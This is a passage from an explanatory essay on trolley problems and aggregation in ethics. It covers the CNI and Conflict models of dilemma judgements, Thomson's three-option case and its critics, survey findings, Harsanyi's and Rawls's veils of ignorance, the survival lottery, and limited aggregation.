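| Norm requires acting, acting does more harm than good | 60% | 20% | 60% |

All three groups look identical in the ordinary dilemma. The second row distinguishes the careless group, who are just as willing to break a norm when doing so makes things worse. Process dissociation uses only these two rows, so it can't distinguish the rule-followers from the passive group. It gives both groups a score of 0.2 for concern with outcomes and 0.75 for rejecting harm. The bottom half of the table separates them, because the rule-followers act much more often when a norm requires action.

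A researcher could calculate *C*, *N* and *I* from the percentages alone. For the rule-followers, *C* is the top row minus the second, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The fourth row minus the second, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, equals (1 − *C*) × *N*, so *N* is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The second row, 0.2, equals (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × (1 − *I*), so *I* is 0.5.

This can change how researchers interpret the finding that people with more psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices in ordinary dilemmas. Their choices may not reflect greater concern for total welfare. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer report that in studies with the CNI model, these people tend to score lower on both *C* and *N*. They resemble the careless group in the table, since neither the consequences nor the norms have much influence on their answers.

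### When the two concerns pull apart

The CNI model cannot represent someone who feels torn. If a response follows the consequences, the norm has no effect on it in the model, even if the person feels strongly about both. The model also assumes that *C* is the same in every kind of dilemma, although saving five lives should attract more attention than sparing somebody mild discomfort.

In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's *Conflict model*, *C* and *N* can vary between kinds of dilemma, and participants can skip a question. When norms and consequences favour different choices, a person may notice the conflict. If they resolve it, they follow the consequences with probability *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which would be about 29% for the imaginary rule-followers, and otherwise follow the norm. If they can't resolve it, they skip the question.

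The researchers tested the Conflict model with 1,013 people, who rated how torn they felt from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 2 points higher when norms and consequences conflicted. The model also predicted the answers better than versions of the CNI model with a skip option.

Its measure of conflict was less convincing. The measure correlated with how torn people felt at 0.34 among participants who were encouraged to skip when undecided, but at only 0.13 among those who were discouraged from skipping. The instructions also changed how often people skipped dilemmas with a conflict, from 2% of the time without encouragement to about 13% with it.

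### Harming for the total and giving to strangers

Someone who would push the man off the footbridge because five lives matter more than one may still be unwilling to give up much for strangers. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale therefore has separate statements for the two attitudes. Its four statements about instrumental harm include one that accepts torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb and one that accepts a short period of political oppression, in both cases only if nothing else would work. Its five statements about impartial beneficence include the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere.

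Someone could easily agree with the statements about harm and reject those about giving. Pushing the heavy man has no downside for the person who does it except perhaps guilt, so someone who feels little guilt will find it easier. Giving away spare money is a sacrifice even for a person with no moral qualms. A high score for instrumental harm can therefore reflect concern for total welfare, indifference to the victim or both, and only concern for total welfare would give the person a reason to make sacrifices of their own.

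Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer looked for signs of each motive in 787 people. They sorted these people into four groups by asking whose answers they approved of when two invented participants disagreed, first about sacrificial dilemmas and then about whether people must give up luxuries to save strangers' lives. About 54% sided with the participant who rejected sacrifices, 22% sided with the one who accepted them, and 10% defended the double-effect distinction. The remaining 14% had no clear preference about sacrifices but thought that people must help strangers, while the other groups thought helping was optional.

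Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that the 22% do want to reduce harm, but that this concern doesn't extend to making personal sacrifices for strangers. Callousness alone doesn't explain the group's judgements. Within the group, people with more psychopathic traits paid less attention to the consequences, and the group as a whole was more critical of selfish choices than the people who rejected all sacrifices were.

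Participants also faced a version of the Switch case in which they could save the five by sacrificing either a stranger or themselves. The 22% who had approved of sacrifices tended to choose the stranger. Only the group who thought that people must help strangers preferred to sacrifice themselves.

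## May you impose on someone a cost that you would not bear yourself?

Many people who would sacrifice a stranger to save five others would not take the stranger's place. Thomson came to think this reluctance matters morally. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she withdrew her earlier view of the Switch case and argued that the bystander must not turn the trolley.

Mahon recounts that Thomson's graduate student Alex Friedman had examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem, including Thomson's own, and shown that none worked. Friedman concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley. If so, nobody has to explain why he may turn it but may not push the heavy man, because he may do neither. Thomson agreed, but she needed an argument because so many people find it obvious that he may turn it.

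### The three-option case

Thomson gave the bystander a further choice. The switch now works in two directions. One sends the trolley towards a workman, and the other sends it down a track where the bystander himself is standing. He can let the five die, kill the workman or kill himself. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, examines the argument that Thomson built on this case, which runs roughly as follows:

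1. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and can pay what it costs, may do it only by paying the cost himself. So the bystander may not kill the workman if he could save the five by killing himself.
2. Nobody has to die to save five strangers, so the bystander may decline to turn the trolley onto himself.
3. If he declines, he must let the five die.
4. In the ordinary Switch case, he can't pay the cost himself. But if he would not have paid it anyway, it would be indecent of him to think he had any right to charge it to the workman. So he may not turn the trolley.
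5. Some bystanders would have paid. But the workman may be less generous, and has no duty to be generous, so they may not turn the trolley either.

A bystander who wanted to be fair might toss a coin to decide whether he or the workman should die. Thomson rejected this too, because she thought it unfair to expose the workman to a 50% risk of death for a rescue that the bystander has no duty to carry out.

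The philosopher Peter Unger had used a similar case in 1996 to reach a different conclusion. In Kamm's summary, a bystander can turn a trolley away from six people and towards either three people or one. Unger thought the bystander may turn it towards the three, but that anyone prepared to do that should turn it towards the one instead, even if he is the one. Unger and Thomson both wanted people to treat themselves as they treat others. A bystander can do that by being ready to sacrifice either himself or the workman, or by sacrificing neither, so consistency alone doesn't tell him whether to save the five.

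### From three options to two

Kamm doubts that a conclusion about a choice among three options carries over to a choice between two. For example, it is wrong for a passer-by to kill a murderer if shooting him in the leg would stop the murder, but killing him may be permissible if that is the only way to stop it.

Thomson could answer that the passer-by would actually use the extra option, while her bystander would not, so removing the bystander's option should change nothing. Kamm replies that even an unused option can matter. Someone choosing between himself and another person may have to treat the two alike, or at least give them equal chances. The bystander in the ordinary Switch case isn't making that choice, so he would not have this duty. A person could therefore accept the first step of Thomson's argument and still turn the trolley in the ordinary case, though Kamm herself rejects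 that step.

### Is a hypocrite's act wrong?

The fourth step infers what a bystander may do from what he can decently think of himself. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, argues that this inference fails. Suppose that saving five people requires blackening one person's toenail, and the bystander is too selfish to blacken his own. He can hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but Shaver thinks he should do so rather than let the five die.

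Shaver's other example is a president who avoided the draft when young. The president may be wrong to feel entitled to conscript others, but this past doesn't affect whether conscription is right. That depends on whether the gain in military strength is worth the loss of liberty.

Kamm makes a similar point about taxes. Suppose a government may tax rich people a small amount to save many lives, but ought to tax the very richest first. If it spares the very richest and taxes the merely rich, it does something wrong, but Kamm holds that this alone does not make it impermissible to tax the merely rich.

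Thomson has a reply to the toenail example, which is that the bystander has a duty to give up a toenail but not his life. Perhaps people may impose on others only the costs they would have had a duty to bear themselves. Under this rule, whether the bystander would be willing to bear the cost no longer matters.

Shaver gives two reasons to doubt the rule. First, he thinks people are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than that the rule is correct. Second, the rule lacks an obvious rationale. Plausibly, nobody has to die for strangers because people may give their own lives special weight. That explains why the bystander may spare himself, but not why he must spare the workman, whose life is not his own.

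Thomson could also say that an indecent act is wrong in itself, and doesn't merely reveal a bad character. Mahon quotes an example of hers in which a boy eats a whole box of his own chocolates while his little brother watches. Thomson calls this indecent but not unjust, and accepts that he ought to share. If turning the trolley is indecent in the same way, the bystander has a reason not to do it. But that reason would have to be stronger than the reason to save five lives, and Shaver thinks it is clearly weaker. If the bystander is too frightened to sacrifice himself, letting five people die makes his conduct worse.

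The fourth step also has an odd consequence. As Shaver points out, an unwilling bystander could hand the switch to someone braver, and nothing in this step would make it wrong for that person to turn the trolley. The workman would die in the same way and for the same reason. If he has a moral claim to be spared, it is hard to see why that claim should depend on the courage of whoever is at the switch.

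In *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, Simkulet (2013) grants that the bystander may be a hypocrite but doubts that hypocrisy could make killing one person worse than letting five die, if killing and letting die are even roughly comparable. Thomson's argument therefore still depends on killing being much worse than letting die. She came to accept that it is, as Foot had, but Mahon quotes her admitting that she knew of "no thoroughly convincing account" of why.

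### Imposing a cost and volunteering for one

Kamm's main objection is that Thomson runs together two things a bystander might do to the workman. He might demand that the workman volunteer to die, which would be hypocritical if he would not volunteer himself. Or he might impose the loss without asking the workman to volunteer for anything. Kamm gives several examples in which people seem free to impose a cost that they would not, and need not, take on themselves:

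- A country may conscript a soldier, although neither he nor the people who drafted him had a duty to volunteer.
- A witness may give evidence that convicts someone else, without having to give evidence against themselves.
- A bystander may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and hit another person. The same bystander need not put up the shield if the trolley would bounce towards them.
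- Someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people instead of to one. If they needed it to stay afloat themselves, they could keep it and let the five drown.

The soldier and the convict are weak comparisons, because citizens arguably owe something to their country and its courts, whereas the workman owes the five nothing. Thomson could accept the last example, because nobody in it kills anyone, but it still counts against her fourth step. If being unwilling to bear a loss yourself were enough to make it wrong to impose that loss on someone else, throwing the life preserver to the five would be wrong too.

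Kamm thinks impartiality requires less of the bystander than Thomson supposed. The bystander must accept that the workman has no duty to volunteer either, and that if their positions were reversed, someone else would be allowed to turn the trolley onto him. William FitzPatrick had proposed a similar principle in 2009, under which one person may sacrifice another only if they recognise the other's equal right to sacrifice them.

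In *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, Di Nucci calls FitzPatrick's principle the law of the jungle, because it favours whoever happens to be standing at the switch. He also asks whether recognising this right would mean that the workman may not defend himself. Kamm's version avoids the second problem, because she thinks the workman may send the trolley back if he can.

The first complaint is partly fair, because luck decides who controls the switch. But the bystander doesn't use that luck to save himself, since he survives whether or not he turns the trolley onto the workman.

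### A bystander who would die for the five

Thomson doubted that a bystander's willingness to die for five strangers would be admirable. She could understand someone dying for their children or friends, or for people they had promised to help. But if a man learned that five strangers needed his organs and volunteered at once, she would see this as "a sign of a serious moral defect". She realised that others might disagree and said she did not rely on this view.

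Di Nucci argues that dying for strangers has no moral value, so people who want to do it can appeal only to their freedom to do as they like with their own lives. That freedom doesn't extend to the workman's life. But the bystander can also justify sacrificing the workman by the survival of the five, which is valuable even if there is nothing admirable about dying for it.

Thomson preferred to rely on the fact that the workman has not agreed to die. FitzPatrick objected that this begs the question, because people who think the bystander may turn the trolley already know that the workman has not agreed. Shaver adds that if the lack of consent settles the matter, the three-option case is unnecessary. Thomson could have made the same point about the original case in 1985.

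So the new part of her argument applies only to bystanders who would not sacrifice themselves, and a bystander may not know whether he would. Di Nucci suggests that he might need to know, or at least have good reason to believe, that he would choose his own death. That condition is hard to meet, given that people overestimate how much money they would give up to spare others from mild shocks.

### The driver

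Thomson still thought that the driver of the trolley must turn it, because he kills five people if he doesn't. In her view, he even has a duty to turn it onto himself if he can. If he refuses, he must still turn it onto the workman, even though this imposes a death he would not accept himself.

To explain the difference, Thomson used the principle that a person must not kill five people if they can kill one instead. Kamm objects that this allows too much. Suppose the driver's only way to avoid hitting the five is to press a button that topples the heavy man off the footbridge. Under Thomson's principle, he must press it, but Kamm thinks he may not. If she is right, how a person kills matters morally, even when the alternative is to kill more people.

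Thomson responds that the problem calls for a moral theory rather than dozens of hypothetical cases, according to Azadegan's *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, a review of the book based on Kamm's lectures. Her complaint is reasonable, although her own argument also began with a verdict on a hypothetical case.

Kamm thinks there is a better argument for Thomson's conclusion than the one Thomson gave. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people. The bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will disconnect a machine he owns that is keeping five other people alive. Kamm thinks he should turn it right. He would be letting five people die rather than killing one, so it is puzzling that in the Switch case he may kill one rather than let five die.

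She tentatively answers that the two groups of five have different complaints. Those on the machine have no claim to go on using it, so they can't complain if he lets the trolley disconnect it. The five on the track can complain about being hit, even though the bystander has no duty to rescue them.

### Three tracks and ordinary judgement

Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser put Thomson's three-option case to visitors to the Moral Sense Test. In their version, Jesse is standing near a switch with a foot stuck in one side track, and another person is walking along the other. Some participants said what Jesse should do, and others read the same story with "you" in place of Jesse. Di Nucci later used the "you" version in his own survey, showing it to one group before the ordinary Switch case and to another group after it.

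| Participants | Kill the other person | Sacrifice oneself | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and Hauser, "Jesse" | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Huebner and Hauser, "you" | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Di Nucci, before the Switch case | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Di Nucci, after the Switch case | 36% | 31% | 33% |

Different ideas of impartiality predict different answers. If a bystander's life counts exactly as much as a stranger's, the bystander should turn the trolley, and it makes no difference which of the two it kills. About four fifths of Huebner and Hauser's participants chose to turn it, and they split fairly evenly between sacrificing themselves and sacrificing the stranger. Some participants may always favour themselves and others never do so, which could produce this split without anyone being indifferent.

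Thomson holds that nobody should kill the other person, but killing them was the most popular answer in both of Huebner and Hauser's versions. Huebner and Hauser concluded that her intuition was radically at odds with common sense. Di Nucci replies that nearly 60% of respondents did not choose to kill the other person, compared with about 10% in the ordinary Switch case. That comparison is misleading, because someone who would rather sacrifice themselves may still think it permissible to kill the other person.

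Kamm's idea of impartiality is compatible with all three answers. To test it, researchers would have to ask participants who would turn the trolley onto a stranger whether they accept that the stranger may turn it onto them.

### Does thinking about self-sacrifice change the ordinary case?

Thomson meant the three-option case to change how people see the ordinary Switch case, and Di Nucci's survey seems to support her. Of the people who had first considered sacrificing themselves, 39% said they should turn the trolley in the Switch case, compared with 67% of those who saw the Switch case first.

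However, any choice between three tracks might make people less sure of themselves. To isolate the effect of self-sacrifice, we need to compare with the group whose third track held another stranger. The figure there was 56%, and the difference isn't reliable. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the groups' answers differ from what we would expect if there were no real difference, is 2.82, below the 3.84 needed to meet the usual 5% standard. With groups of only 75 and 32 people, the results are compatible with self-sacrifice lowering the share by as much as 38 percentage points or raising it by about 3. Di Nucci concedes in a footnote that this weakens his claim.

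The group that considered self-sacrifice first was also unusually reluctant to act. Half of them (37 of 75) chose to do nothing in the three-option case, compared with 18% of Huebner and Hauser's participants, who read the same wording. In the Switch case, which then followed, 46 of the 75 did nothing, but many may have been repeating their previous answer.

If Thomson's fourth step explained the change, the people who refused to turn the trolley should mainly have been those who would not sacrifice themselves. Di Nucci gives only the totals for each question, so we can't tell whether they were. He also asked what people *should* do, so those who refused may not have thought turning the trolley was forbidden.

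Someone with a settled rule of impartiality would give the same answer in all three groups, because the Switch case is the same in each. Di Nucci suggests that the self-sacrifice option may help people see why the act is wrong, which would support Thomson, or may merely lead them to identify with the workman, which would not.

### Jumping and pushing

In the original Footbridge case, the bystander is too light to stop the trolley by jumping. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) removed this restriction and asked 122 students in India and the United States how much they approved of saving several people by sacrificing either themselves or someone else. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

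| Type of case | Sacrificing oneself | Sacrificing someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Footbridge | 3.78 | 3.31 |

Participants preferred self-sacrifice only in the Footbridge cases. If they gave every life equal weight, the two columns would match, as they nearly do in the Switch cases. If they thought that whoever does a good deed should bear the harm it causes, they would have preferred self-sacrifice in both sets of cases. So they may object to the act of pushing someone rather than to making another person bear the harm.

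In a second study, 422 students in Iran and the United States rated a wider range of sacrifices on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave self-sacrifice an average of 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. A rule that counted every life equally would rate all three the same. A parent who sacrifices a child also suffers terribly, so people can't approve of self-sacrifice only because the person who makes it suffers. One difference is that people who sacrifice themselves have agreed to it.

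In a third study, 186 online participants read a description and saw a drawing of the Footbridge case, either from their own viewpoint or from an observer's. From their own viewpoint, participants rated jumping at 4.44 out of 6 and pushing at 3.47. From an observer's viewpoint, they showed no reliable preference. An impartial rule would rank the two acts the same whoever performs them. But the change of viewpoint may also have made the scene less vivid, which could have weakened the objection to pushing.

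### When killing also saves the decider

According to Sachdeva and colleagues, Moore and colleagues (2008) gave participants 24 dilemmas and varied whether the decider was one of the people in danger. Participants were more likely to approve of killing someone when this would also save the decider's own life.

If every life counts equally, it should make no difference whether the decider is among the people saved, as long as the number saved stays the same. Under Thomson's argument, the decider has no extra permission either, since the victim has no more duty to die for the decider than for anyone else. The participants may have been making an exception for self-preservation, much as many people accept that someone may kill even an innocent attacker in self-defence. They could apply that exception impartially if they allowed it to everyone, including a stranger who had to kill them to survive.

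Another possible explanation, according to Sachdeva and colleagues, is that participants were approving of loyalty to the group as well as self-interest, because a decider who is in danger along with others belongs to their group.

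## Is it a mistake to refuse the choice with the highest total?

Refusing to sacrifice one person for five looks like a mistake if an outcome with more total welfare is always better and people should always bring about the better outcome. Anyone who defends the refusal has to deny at least one of these claims. Some philosophers object to adding up different people's gains and losses at all. Others accept adding them up but deny that a higher total is enough to justify killing or injuring someone. The first objection is more radical because it also applies to a rescuer who harms nobody and only has to decide whom to save.

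### Nobody receives the total

People often accept a loss for a larger gain to themselves, for example by going to the dentist. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one person to a whole society. The patient who endures the drill is the same person who later has no toothache, but when one person suffers so that others can gain, the gain does not compensate the sufferer. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and philosophers now call this objection the *separateness of persons*. Robert Nozick made a similar argument in 1974, saying that there are only individual people, each with one life, and no further social being that bears the loss and enjoys the gain.

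If one person loses 10 so that five others each avoid losing 4, total welfare rises by 10, but nobody ends up 10 better off.

Utilitarians can reply that they know people are separate, but think a loss matters equally whoever suffers it, so five such losses matter more than one. The objection also can't explain the usual verdicts about trolleys, since the workman on the side track is just as separate from the five as the heavy man is. To rule out the push, Nozick also needed the idea that rights are *side constraints*, or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good.

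According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, Rawls rejected utilitarianism because its practical consequences conflicted with his moral intuitions. Someone who doesn't share those intuitions has less reason to reject utilitarianism.

### Five lives or one

John Taurek went further in 1977. He took up Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either five patients or one, whom he called David. Taurek thought that if David owned the drug, David could keep it without wronging the five, because he values his own life more than theirs. A friend of David's could give him the drug for a similar reason. Taurek inferred that nobody has a general duty to save the five. He argued that no one would suffer the loss of five lives, since each person would lose only their own. If all six were strangers to him, he said, he would toss a coin to give each an equal chance of surviving.

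Tossing the coin saves either five people or one, so it saves three on average, two fewer than giving the drug to the five.

Derek Parfit answered in 1978 that David's permission to keep the drug may show only that people can give their own lives extra weight. A stranger has no such reason to favour David. A rescuer who saves the five still gives David the same weight as everyone else, Parfit argued: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He also held that a sum of suffering can be real even if no one person feels all of it.

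Parfit's reply seems right about strangers, and most people agree with his conclusion. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of the public, asked whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one, and an overwhelming majority chose the five. But Taurek's defenders already accept that tossing a coin is counterintuitive, and Henning (2023) describes critics of aggregation who still deny that people ought to save the greater number.

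### Jones in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why numbers matter in such rescues without adding up welfare. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He allowed objections to a principle only on behalf of a single person, so he compared complaints one at a time.

If a rescuer can save either one stranger or another, the two strangers' complaints balance. If a second person is added to one side, a principle that still let the rescuer save either side would treat that person's life as if it made no difference. Scanlon objected that such a principle does not give each person's claim "the same moral force" (quoted in Tomlin, 2017, *On Limited Aggregation*), so he held that the extra person breaks the tie. Michael Otsuka and others doubt that Scanlon can make this argument, because the extra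 person's complaint succeeds only in combination with someone else's, and combining complaints looks a lot like adding them up.

Scanlon's best-known example involves unequal harms. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits until it ends, but the shocks will continue.

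Suppose Jones's hour of pain counts as a loss of 1,000, and each viewer would lose 0.001 from the interruption. Two million viewers would lose 2,000 in total, so a utilitarian would leave Jones in pain until the match ends. Scanlon thought the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his. Hart points out that pure aggregation would require leaving Jones in pain even if each viewer's loss were no worse than a fleeting itch.

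### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi gave one of the most influential arguments for choosing the highest total. He asked what a self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the Switch case, someone who doesn't know which of the six people they are has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the bystander turns the trolley and a 1/6 chance if he doesn't. In the exchange among the six, their expected loss is about 1.7 (10 ÷ 6) if the exchange goes ahead and about 3.3 (20 ÷ 6) if it doesn't.

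This works for any number of people. If *n* people end up with welfare *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, the chooser's expected welfare is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

If a chooser has an equal chance of being any of the *n* people affected, their expected welfare is the total divided by *n*. As long as *n* stays the same, the option with the highest total is always the best gamble for them. If impartial people would choose that option, those who refuse it seem to be favouring someone.

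Rawls also imagined people choosing behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides who they will be, but his version hides the odds of occupying each position too. Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, describe Harsanyi's veil as thin and Rawls's as thick. Rawls thought that people who didn't know the odds would play safe and make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called *maximin*. Maximin rejects the exchange among the six, because the most anyone can lose is 10 if it goes ahead and 4 if it doesn't. It gives no guidance in the trolley cases, because somebody dies either way.

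Experiments don't clearly favour either theory. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, describe research in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups agree on a principle for distributing income without knowing what their own income would be. Most groups wanted the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum for everyone. No group chose the principle Rawls had predicted.

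Rawls's original objection also applies to Harsanyi's chooser. Someone who gambles with their own prospects accepts the risk for a benefit they may receive. The heavy man on the footbridge accepted no such risk, and he never had a five-in-six chance of being among those saved. Choosing for six people as if they were six possible futures of one person assumes that gains to some can make up for a loss to another, which Rawls denied. The choice still rests on that assumption if, as Harsanyi could say, the imaginary odds are only a way to remove bias.

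### The survival lottery

The odds are the same if a surgeon kills one healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients, so Harsanyi's argument seems to support the surgeon too. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris proposed a policy of this kind, the *survival lottery*. Everyone receives a number. Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number at random and doctors kill the person who holds it.

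Suppose that in a population of a million, 600 people a year die because they can't get an organ transplant, that everyone is equally likely to need one, and that one healthy person's organs can save five people. The lottery would kill 120 people and save all 600. Each person's yearly risk of dying from organ failure or the lottery would fall from 6 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000.

Practical objections include that people might take less care of their health or live in fear of the draw. Harris responded to the second by suggesting that the chance of being drawn might be lower than the existing risk of dying on the roads. He mainly wanted to challenge the belief that killing is worse than letting die. The patients could argue that they are as innocent as the person whose number comes up, and that doctors who refuse to use the available organs are choosing who will die.

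Most people still find the lottery appalling. If they are right, reducing everyone's risk is not enough to justify killing someone, and the reason can't be that small benefits shouldn't be added up, since each patient's life is at stake. Tomlin argues more generally that someone can believe a rescuer ought to save the many, however small their individual claims, and still deny that anyone may kill one person to save them, or that this person must volunteer to die.

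Paulo and Pölzler describe an argument by Peter Singer and colleagues that people behind a thin veil might also choose to favour patients with longer to live. If one patient would gain 40 years from a treatment and another would gain 10, someone with an even chance of being either would gain an average of 20 years if doctors treat the first and only 5 if they treat the second. Harris rejected this conclusion. According to course notes from Pomona College, one of his replies is that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live.

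### Does the refusal depend on something irrelevant?

A *debunking argument* tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it comes from. In 2008 Greene argued that people refuse to push the heavy man because they are emotionally averse to harming someone up close. As Paulo and Pölzler summarise it, he thought that whether a harm is "personal" in this way makes no moral difference, so judgements that depend on this are unlikely to be true.

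Singer had made a similar argument from evolution in 2005. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or throwing things, so natural selection could have given them a strong aversion to such acts, but not to killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether our distant ancestors could have killed in the same way.

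Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the brain scans add nothing to Greene's argument. The argument depends on the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, which no scan can establish. People have to judge that using the kind of intuition that Greene distrusts. Berker also pointed out that evolution presumably shaped our concern for saving lives too, so an argument from evolutionary origins could count against both sides.

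People could still learn from Greene's research that their judgements respond to something they consider trivial. Someone who thinks they object to using the heavy man as a means might discover that they only object to pushing him. But in McHugh and colleagues' experiment, using a death as a means affected judgements more than force did. A debunker therefore also has to show that using someone as a means is morally irrelevant, which is much harder to take for granted than the irrelevance of force.

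Some evidence suggests that people are only weakly committed to the principle that intending a harm is worse than causing it incidentally. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016), participants who considered the trolley and footbridge problems together tended to reject it. Comparing cases may correct an error, or people may value looking consistent.

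Most philosophers still refuse, and they have had the most opportunity to consider these arguments. In PhilPeople's *Footbridge* (2020), a survey with 1,740 respondents, 56% accepted or leaned towards not pushing the man and 22% towards pushing him. Almost all the rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer.

### From headaches to lives

Alastair Norcross has argued since the 1990s that people accept the consequences of aggregation in other cases, even though it looks callous in the case of Jones. A lower speed limit on motorways would save some lives, and its main drawback would be slightly longer journeys. Most people don't think a government must keep lowering the limit until nobody dies, so they seem to accept that many small conveniences can outweigh a few deaths.

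Norcross also argued that anyone who allows some aggregation will find it hard to stop. Suppose that one death is less bad than some number of people losing their legs, that this is less bad than some larger number losing a foot, and so on in small steps down to mild headaches. If "less bad than" carries through a chain of comparisons, as "shorter than" does, then one death must be less bad than a sufficiently large number of mild headaches.

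To avoid this conclusion, people must reject a step, deny that the comparisons form a chain, or refuse to add up harms across people even when the harms are close in size. The third response also has a drawback, because it requires saving one person from death instead of saving a million from paralysis.

### Counting only claims that are close enough

*Limited aggregation* is an attempt to keep both common judgements. In Kamm's version, some gains and losses are too small to count when someone else has much more at stake. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also spare a third person a sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be wrong for the rescuer to choose whom to save on the basis of the sore throat.

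Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) turned the idea into a rule. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, giving more weight to stronger ones.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims count by asking what people may do for themselves. Someone may spend their own resources on preventing their own paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, but may not do the same to prevent a headache. On this view, paraplegia is therefore relevant to death and a headache isn't. Thomson (2008) also appeals to permissible self-concern, but uses it to forbid imposing a loss on someone else rather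 than to decide which claims count.

Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. They judged whether it would be right, if the group were large enough, to save a group of people from paraplegia, or from a headache, instead of saving one young adult's life.

| Enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death | Enough headaches could | Share of answers |
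|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 63.9% |
| No | No | 31.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% |

Only about 4% gave the utilitarian pattern of answers. These respondents aren't representative of the public or even of philosophers in general, but the result suggests that limited aggregation appeals to more people than the few who have defended it in print.

The standard objection is that the view makes choices inconsistent. Suppose that a claim to be spared death has a strength of 100, a severe impairment 11 and a mild impairment 1.2. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A severe impairment is then relevant to death, and a mild one is relevant to a severe one but not to death. A rescuer can save one of these groups:

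| Group | Who is in it | Sum of claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 person facing death | 100 |
| B | 10 people facing severe impairment | 110 |
| C | 100 people facing mild impairment | 120 |

The rescuer should save C over B and B over A, but A over C, because the mild impairments don't count against a death. These judgements form a circle, which a utilitarian avoids by always saving C.

Suppose the rescuer is about to save C instead of B when they learn about the dying person in A. The claims in C then stop counting, which leaves B with the larger sum. The rescuer should switch from C to B, even though the news was about A and they still won't save A.

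Kamm and Voorhoeve defend the switch as a matter of respect. They argue that it would be disrespectful to leave someone to die in order to prevent mild impairments, but not in order to prevent severe ones. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problems that such circles create. Tomlin accepts the appeal to respect in this case but describes others that it can't explain.

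In one of them, a lifeboat crew is heading for the 100 people in C, whose claims are worth 120 in total, when it learns that the dying person is with them. If the crew must compare every claim with the strongest one present, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. That leaves only the dying person's claim of 100 in C, against 110 in B, so the crew must turn the boat around *because* someone in C is dying.

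Voorhoeve's rule could instead compare each claim only with those in the opposing group. The crew then carries on, but this version has a different problem. Suppose ten people facing mild impairment join group A and a billion more like them join group B. The ten count because they compete with the severe impairments in B, and they raise A's total to 112, but the billion don't count because they compete with a death in A. The rule therefore requires the rescuer to save A, although B was the better choice before anyone joined and has gained far more people.

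The lifeboat case is more damaging than the circle, since nobody could explain to the dying person how turning the boat around respects them. Mann (2026) develops limited aggregation further and defends it against prominent objections. An inconsistency in limited aggregation doesn't prove that utilitarians are right about Jones, since it may only mean that nobody has yet found the correct rule for cases between the extremes.

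### Before and after the loser is known

Each of Norcross's drivers gains from quicker journeys and shares the risk of a crash, whereas Jones suffers all the pain and gains nothing. An *ex ante* judgement is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows who will lose, while an *ex post* judgement is based on how people end up.

Suppose ten million people have a headache, and a pill will cure them but kill one of them, whom nobody can identify in advance. Judged by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante), the pill offers relief at a one-in-ten-million risk of death, which most people would gladly accept. Judged by the outcome (ex post), one person dies so that the others can avoid a headache. Limited aggregation permits the pill if applied ex ante and forbids it if applied ex post. Applied ex post, it probably also forbids driving to the shops, which gives many people a small benefit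 but kills a few.

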